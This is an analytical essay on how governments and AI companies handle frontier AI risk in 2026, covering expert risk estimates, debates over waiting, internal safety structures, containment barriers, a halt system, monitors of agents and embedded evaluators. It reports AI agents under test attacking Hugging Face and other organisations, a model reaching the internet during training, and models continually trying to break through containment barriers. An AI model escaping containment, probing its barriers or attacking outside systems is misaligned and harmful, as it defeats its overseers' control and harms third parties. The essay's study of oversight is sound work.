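Slowness alone doesn't show that these governments misjudged AI. European commissioners spent September asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe's economy if no other country followed, a concern similar to the developers' reason for not slowing down alone. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had warned in 2025 that if America and China had all the leading AI companies, Europe might have the world's best regulations and nothing to regulate. Individual officials may also have avoided action because a false alarm would have brought them more blame than a missed danger.

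### What 272 experts expected

Governments that wait accept some risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate that risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. They estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it.

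| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate under business as usual was at least 10%. The experts considered users and the public most exposed, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

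These figures are easy to misread. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can do. The researchers describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They also warn against treating the 18 risks as independent, because the risks probably overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Governments also could not tell from the 2022 forecasting tournament whose estimates of such risks to trust.

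Comparing the two columns is more useful. The experts thought that affordable measures could remove nearly half the risk from dangerous capabilities and from weapons, which suggests that delay would leave avoidable risk in place. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

### Washington in autumn 2026

On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A few days later The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that America already had one. At the UN that month he promised to reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

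His tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that while AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

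The administration changed its language on AI more than its policy. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) complains that it has renamed the government's AI testing centre twice but left it inside the Commerce Department. In late November Trump threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make "Super Intelligence" the technology's official name. Kornbluh campaigns for stronger oversight and chose examples that embarrass the administration.

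The administration may have misjudged the danger, or it may have cared more about other things. Trump's stated priorities are innovation and staying ahead of China, and they explain most of his record. A president who took the risk seriously but was more afraid of losing to China might also accept guardrails in principle, oppose strong ones and put a task force under an intelligence chief. The June order suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models fits those priorities too.

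Those priorities do not explain the word "hoax", which denies that there is a risk to weigh, or why people who share them disagree with the policy. Two former officials who guided AI policy under presidents of different parties wrote *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026). They too want America to win its contest with authoritarian powers, but they thought Washington lacked urgency about the immediate risks to national security.

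The administration probably underestimated the danger in September, at least in public. But politicians often say things they don't believe, and Trump may have used "hoax" mainly to dismiss Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, published two days earlier. Internal forecasts and intelligence briefings would be much better evidence than public statements. If they described a serious risk and the president chose to accept it, critics could dispute his values but not call him badly informed.

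### The argument for waiting

Some experts think governments would be right not to hurry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, each of which has its own speed limit. The paper argues that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it, so governments should watch how fast adoption grows, not how fast models improve. If that is right, the delay formula needs a doubling time for adoption, which could be much longer than 3.6 months.

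Those who favor waiting cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it. Adoption of AI can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

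Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from what doctors already knew.

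Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo after losing its licence to operate. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went worse. Regulators were slow, partly because harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to prove than harm from a car.

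Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act by building resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. A government can hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen computer systems against attack. All of these measures would help whether AI turned out to be ordinary or extremely dangerous.

Those who argue for waiting oppose early restrictions, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on publishing their weights. They think determined states and criminals would get around such rules, which would also leave AI in the hands of a few companies. A mistake by one of those companies could then affect everyone who relied on its model. Early rules can also lock the wrong categories into law, as the first drafts of the AI Act nearly did. And because nobody has a sound method for calculating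 the chance of an AI catastrophe, they doubt that governments can use such estimates to justify restricting people's freedom.

The case for waiting depends on how much harm a late rule could still prevent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a technology is dangerous. Restricting it now would prevent a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and waste 30 if it is not, for an average net benefit of 9 (30 gained minus 21 wasted). A government that waited until it knew the answer would never waste the 30, but it would prevent only part of the loss. Waiting would be worth 15 on average if a late rule could still prevent half the loss, but only 3 if it could prevent a tenth. With these invented numbers, waiting is better if a late rule would prevent more than 30% of the loss.

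If AI adoption takes decades, a late rule can still prevent a good deal of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would change if people adopted AI in important jobs so quickly that regulators could not act in time. They had seen no examples of this when they wrote.

### The reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors can open ChatGPT on a phone. One survey found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of them never asked their institutions for permission, so institutional caution did little to slow adoption.

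These surveys show that a regulator who counted only official purchases would miss much of the AI use. They don't fully refute the original point, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, and a doctor who checks a treatment plan with AI still makes the decision.

More importantly, the group argues that a few users matter far more than the rest, AI companies most of all, because they can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready. The AI Futures Project expected AI to be improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems could then help remove other obstacles to adoption. In that case, slow adoption in the wider economy would offer little protection, because the dangerous change would happen inside a few companies. The group adds that progress can be continuous and still dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

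The group also rejects the idea that uncertainty is a reason to wait. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. One camp extrapolated its exponential growth, while the other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare. The second camp's rule is a good one in general, but it was wrong in this case. COVID-19 is a favourable example for the group's argument, which the group partly acknowledges by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. But the argument doesn't need the example to conclude that being unable to calculate a risk is no reason to treat it as zero.

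In practice the two sides agree on a lot. The AI Futures Project also supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

### Which side 2026 supported

In most of the economy, adoption in 2026 looked fairly normal. Waymo provided only around 1% of American ride-hailing trips, and hospitals were still training radiologists. The United Nations panel reported that over a billion people used conversational AI every week, but cited mixed evidence of its effect on jobs. One study found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under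 different institutions, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Events inside AI companies looked more like the AI Futures Project's account. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up the company's research. That is well short of systems that improve themselves without people, but it happened within about a year and a half of the essay that called such systems unlikely to arrive suddenly.

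The attack on Hugging Face is a serious problem for the normal-technology view because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, and nobody had put them to use. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected a badly behaved system to fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the test harmed another company.

Yet the attack offers some support for resilience. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, so the target's defences worked better than the developer's. However, two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

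The case for waiting is reasonable for rules about how hospitals, courts and employers use AI. They adopt it slowly enough for regulators to learn from early mistakes, and a premature rule could easily lock in the wrong categories. The case is much weaker for rules about what developers do with unreleased models. These can improve several-fold in a year, outsiders see little of them, and they have already caused harm outside the companies that built them.

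### Does it take a crisis?

Some analysts doubt that governments will act before something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules "may only become politically feasible in the event of a crisis". The historical evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

A crisis can push a government to pass a major law. In the United States, a bill to strengthen the regulation of medicines was struggling in Congress until the thalidomide disaster in 1962, and it became law within months. But a crisis is not always necessary. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without an AI disaster to prompt it, though the Act covers only one region and took years to come into force.

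A crisis does not always lead to stronger regulation. After Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, Congress took powers away from the agency that had given the warning. The attack on Hugging Face led to investigations and to changes at OpenAI, but by late September Congress had not passed any AI safety bills in response.

To test the hypothesis, someone would have to say in advance how large a crisis must be, what counts as action and how soon it should follow. Otherwise, a supporter could dismiss any crisis that produced no law as too small, including the attack, since nobody died, and no evidence could count against the hypothesis. Famous examples won't show whether it is true, because people remember thalidomide partly for the law that followed and tend to forget disasters that changed nothing.

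## Changes proposed inside AI companies

AI companies can change how they make decisions without waiting for a law or a disaster. Management scholars, psychologists and accident investigators have suggested many ways to do this, but few have strong evidence behind them.

### Separate units for a new technology

Christensen's remedy for market leaders that neglect a new product was to give it to a separate unit. In 2004 O’Reilly and Tushman, in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, examined how well this works. They followed 35 attempts at breakthrough products by 15 business units in nine industries, and sorted them by where each project sat in the company:

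| Where the project sat | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| In a team drawn from several departments | 9 | None |
| In an independent unit with no ties to senior management | 4 | None |
| In an independent unit whose leaders worked closely with senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The newspaper *USA Today* tried both kinds of independent unit. In 1995 it set up its website on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. Other executives saw the site as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and lost talented people. In 2000 the publisher kept the website separate but had its head meet the newspaper's editor daily, and tied executives' bonuses to the growth of the whole business. He also dismissed 40% of his executive team. The site became profitable enough to help the company through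 the dot-com crash.

The gap between 90% and almost nothing is too large to be chance, but the structure may not have caused all of it. Executives like to work closely with projects that are going well, so success may have produced some of the close ties. Eight projects moved to the fourth structure from another, and seven improved. But companies usually reorganise a project when it is doing badly, and some would have recovered anyway. The sample of isolated units is also tiny. Even if such units succeeded half the time, four in a row would fail about once in 16 tries.

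O'Reilly and Tushman found an exception for new products that directly replaced old ones, where ordinary departments did as well as separate units. A new AI model usually replaces its predecessor, so the study gives developers little reason to build it in a separate unit.

Safety work is a different case, because a safety team's job includes slowing other teams down. Independence protects it from their deadlines but can also leave it without influence. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to study how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned the following May, complaining that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it. This resembles what happened to the *USA Today* website. A safety unit probably needs a budget that product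 managers can't cut and a seat in the meeting where they decide on a release. Those managers' pay may also need to depend partly on safety, since the unit has no sales to offer them.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A seat in the meeting is of little use if everyone there agrees too quickly. A popular remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement, and described one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation an injured person should get, and learned that two other people also favoured a low sum while a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for the dissent. Nemeth's team had written all the arguments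 in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The sincere dissenter led people to think about both sides. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had now heard the other side.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of people's solutions. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one who really disagreed with the assigned position, and one who really agreed with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. So a chairman who thanks a worried engineer for "playing devil's advocate" may make the worry easier to ignore.

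Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The researchers divided the facts so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what all three members knew. Groups whose members had all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided found the best candidate more often, even if nobody's first choice was right, mainly because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly. Turner found that facts were scattered in the same way before real disasters.

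Assigned dissent is still better than none. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that took an expert's recommendation. Devil's advocacy also compares reasonably well with another artificial method, dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) found across 25 groups that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

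These were all short exercises in which nobody risked a career. A company can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can find out who already disagrees. For example, OpenAI could have asked each expert tester for a written verdict on the 2025 GPT-4o update before anyone saw the favourable test scores.

Staff will give honest verdicts only if they think it is safe. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October, wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal OpenAI memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*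 (Constantin, 2026). A formal dissent procedure would do little to reassure employees who believe Balesni's account.

### The 30% claim about pre-mortems

A pre-mortem makes criticism less risky by making it everybody's task. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Before a team commits to a plan, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed disastrously. Members spend a few minutes privately writing down reasons for the failure, then take turns reading out one each. At an AI company the leader might say, "It is March, and the model we released in December has helped somebody shut down a hospital. What happened?" An engineer who would hesitate to call the launch unsafe can answer that question without seeming disloyal.

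Experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 don't support advocates' frequent claim that pre-mortems make people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The figure comes from Klein's article, which attributes it to those experiments. The researchers counted and classified the reasons people gave for an event but didn't check whether the reasons were correct, so any extra ones might have been useless. They also found that the difference in the reasons people gave came mainly from treating the event as certain, and hardly at all from imagining it in the past.

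Better evidence comes from a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, in which 178 people evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, including simply criticising it. This is useful against overconfidence, but the experiment didn't show that anyone then wrote a better plan. A pre-mortem takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway. It works less well against a danger that none of the participants can imagine, and the leader doesn't have to act on the list.

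### NASA's independent technical authority

Thiokol's engineers did speak up before the Challenger launch, but their managers overruled them. The board that investigated the Columbia accident therefore proposed giving the decision to different people. It noticed that the managers who granted waivers from NASA's safety requirements also had to keep the shuttle on schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority that alone could grant waivers, would decide which events counted as anomalies, and would separately verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

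NASA set up a version in 2005, in which its chief engineer gave specialists personal authority over technical fields. NASA soon replaced this with a broader system that gave engineering, safety and medical staff their own lines of reporting to the agency's leadership.

The arrangement was seriously tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to endorse the launch because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to go ahead, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials accepted this because they were more worried about losing the shuttle than losing the crew. The shuttle returned safely.

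So the technical authority could not stop a launch if the head of the agency disagreed, but it did change how objections were handled. In 1986 NASA's most senior managers never learned that engineers had objected, whereas in 2006 two named officials objected in writing and the administrator publicly took responsibility for overruling them. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but it had also flown safely 24 times before Challenger, so the later record is weak evidence that the reform worked.

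A binding veto might make its holder as overcautious as a drug reviewer. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to NASA's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and since 2024 a board committee has been able to delay a release. The value of that power depends on whether the committee hears about objections in time.

### Lessons from organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station because they did dangerous work with very few accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, and the ship diverted all its aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day the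 commander praised the sailor in front of everyone. The researchers found that such organisations paid close attention to small errors and, in an emergency, let whoever knew most take charge, whatever their rank.

These habits address the normalisation of deviance directly. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they can't tell how many other organisations had the same habits and failed. Some good records are also due largely to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined America's nuclear forces, which seemed to fit the theory well, and found a long list of near-disasters. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer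 had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

An aircraft carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times with equipment whose faults it knows well, and practises until the right response is automatic. A frontier developer would find this hard to copy, because it replaces its models every few months and each one may fail in a new way. It can much more easily reward employees who report mistakes, as the carrier rewarded the sailor.

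### Auditors and the three lines of defence

Someone also has to check that safeguards are working. In 2026, Anthropic discovered a gap in its filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests that had lasted eleven months, the kind of fault an auditor should find. Many companies organise such checks using the "three lines of defence". The first line is the managers who build and sell a product and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line advise and challenge them. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of both and reports to the board instead of to management.

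*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use this model. The first line would run from research leads and product managers up to the executives responsible for them. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In 2022 the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but neither they nor smaller AI laboratories appeared to use the full model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that auditors are especially useful where dangerous abilities can arise unnoticed, but warns that senior managers can capture the auditors.

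The model is common, but hardly anyone has tested it. In a 2015 survey of auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some evidence supports internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though they might simply have felt reassured by being audited.

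The clearest warning comes from banking. Schuett cites an analysis by Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, who found that second-line staff often worked so closely with the people making money that they came to share their attitude to risk, and often lacked the expertise to challenge them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, which a US Senate subcommittee found had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. When the office ran up against one limit, it adopted a new way of calculating risk that roughly halved the reported figure, and the bank's reviewers approved it. The following year a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security".

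An AI company could easily repeat this. Few people understand frontier models well, and most of those who do want to work on building them. The second line would have to recruit from the first, and might see only the test results the first line chose to share. Regularly rotating staff through audit would help with expertise, but an auditor who hopes to return to research next year has a reason to be lenient.

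### Safety cases

A safety case gives auditors and reviewers something specific to check. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". It then lists what must be true for the claim to hold, perhaps that the model can't reach the internet and that staff would notice if it did, and gives evidence for each. This helps against both wrong categories and habituation, because people have to write down their assumptions before they get used to seeing them fail. OpenAI's September pause, for example, began when an event contradicted a written assumption.

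Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. But safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, little more than a year after contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, much as NASA had reasoned about its O-rings. They therefore treated the work as a formality and missed the fire hazard.

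OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each gain in ability brings new complications. The difficulty is real, so a document called a safety case may not yet meet the standard that the name suggests. The company's reviewers will need to look hardest for assumptions that everybody considers too obvious to test.

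### OpenAI's November procedures

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now handles a model at three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests the model in closed environments. Employees then use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and finally OpenAI releases it to customers. A safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before each move to a wider stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

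Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than testing it just before public release, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were still at the first stage. At that stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, since it doesn't believe that alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. It has put three barriers between a model in training and the internet, and its strongest models continually try to break through them.

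Several barriers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a single event that defeats all three, such as the theft of an administrator's password, the overall risk is about 1 in 100, or about 80 times as high. The same reasoning applies to three lines of defence whose staff share a blind spot.

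OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system of the same name, which the company can use if the barriers fail. Other models monitor a research model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause a job. Control Room marks the job as stopped and refuses its next request for computing power to produce more output. This takes at most 35 seconds from the order, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses every request by default. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that this default refusal already covers all research on frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research.

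The 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to stop the job. The Next Web (2026) reported that in early September OpenAI required staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In the 20 September incident, people were soon looking at the alert, but according to 日本時事新聞 they stopped the job only two and a half hours later. If the rule covered that training run, they missed its deadline by about two hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect a connection to the internet, which should remove this delay.

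A faster halt would have done even less in July, because nobody could have ordered the agents to stop without knowing what they were doing. The internal software service that the agents were exploiting broke down on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the breakdown as a security incident the next day, but took another 15 days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Most of what the public knows about these procedures comes from OpenAI. The best outside evidence about its safeguards is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the July attack by two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. It confirms that the old safeguards failed, but it appeared in August, before OpenAI had announced the new ones, so it can't confirm that they work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI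 did not send the incident logs when members of Congress asked for them.

Some of the claims would be easy to check. An outside evaluator could have a harmless test agent break through a barrier without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to decide on a halt and to carry it out. The safety reviews are harder to assess without a record of rejected models and overruled objections.

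## Changes proposed for outside oversight

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An outside evaluator can test a company's barriers, or measure how quickly its staff respond to an alert, only if the company allows it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees desks in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the reason for this access. The company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but it can let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

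METR had been studying since August how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. Brinsa notes that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

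METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the finding covers only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

METR's estimates of the speed-up are very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree. Its main benchmark estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

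If the doubling is real, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Computing power was not growing faster, so doubling the overall pace of improvement required methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI helped them about 12-fold, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

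Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models fit a single jump in ability followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders who saw only the public models could not have known that. METR read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

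### Who controls the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

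That argument is also reasonable on safety grounds, since it is odd to publish methods for speeding up AI research while calling for a slowdown. But the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, and that attribution is the finding that matters most for forecasts.

Anthropic's withdrawal of one part of the study seems more worrying than a redaction, because an evaluator whose findings are redacted at least knows what they were. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

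Anthropic's newer terms are better. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the company cannot veto METR's publications and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still had a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable, either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. But that study was about whether models might misbehave, which probably reveals fewer trade secrets than a study of how to build them.

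Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR is open about much of this. It disclosed that one member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

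Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have a stronger position, because a bank can't send them away. Even so, embedding examiners in banks hasn't always worked. After the 2008 crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about what had gone wrong. One told him, "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." In 2012, JPMorgan's routine reports to its federal examiners showed that its Chief Investment Office had breached risk limits, but the examiners did not follow up.

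A false alarm from an embedded evaluator somewhat damages the company's reputation, but it mostly harms people who can't check the evidence. Several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier because of METR's report, and a government might tighten its rules for the same reason. Cotra had warned in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature because nobody has settled methods for it yet.

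### Triggers agreed in advance

An evaluator's finding achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. A trigger sets the response in advance, so that a stated action follows if a measurement passes a stated level. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough to halt trading.

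The trigger has to be set below the dangerous level, because the capability keeps growing between tests. Suppose experts judge that a model with a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous, and evaluators test every six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay formula gives a growth factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. If the trigger were 100 hours, a developer whose model scored 99 could continue and have a 314-hour model by the next test. To prevent this, the trigger has to be 100 ÷ 3.2, or about 31 hours.

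| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Trigger, if 100 hours is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 10 hours |

The table assumes that safeguards take effect at once and that the tests are accurate. If the safeguards take two months to build, the six-month trigger falls to 21 hours. If the test might also understate the model's ability by half, the trigger falls to about 11 hours. Public models had reached 27 hours on METR's tasks by November 2026, so a cautious regulator using this danger level would have had to act by then.

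The estimated growth rate can also be wrong. An official who used the seven-month doubling time from early 2025 would have set the six-month trigger at 55 hours. At the current pace, a model just below that trigger would reach about 175 hours before anyone tested it again.

A low trigger causes false alarms, but frequent testing can shorten them. If growth stays on trend, the safeguards will take effect three months early on average with testing every six months, and only two weeks early with monthly testing. If progress slowed to the old seven-month pace, a model could take almost a year to get from 31 hours to 100, and customers would face unnecessary restrictions for most of that time.

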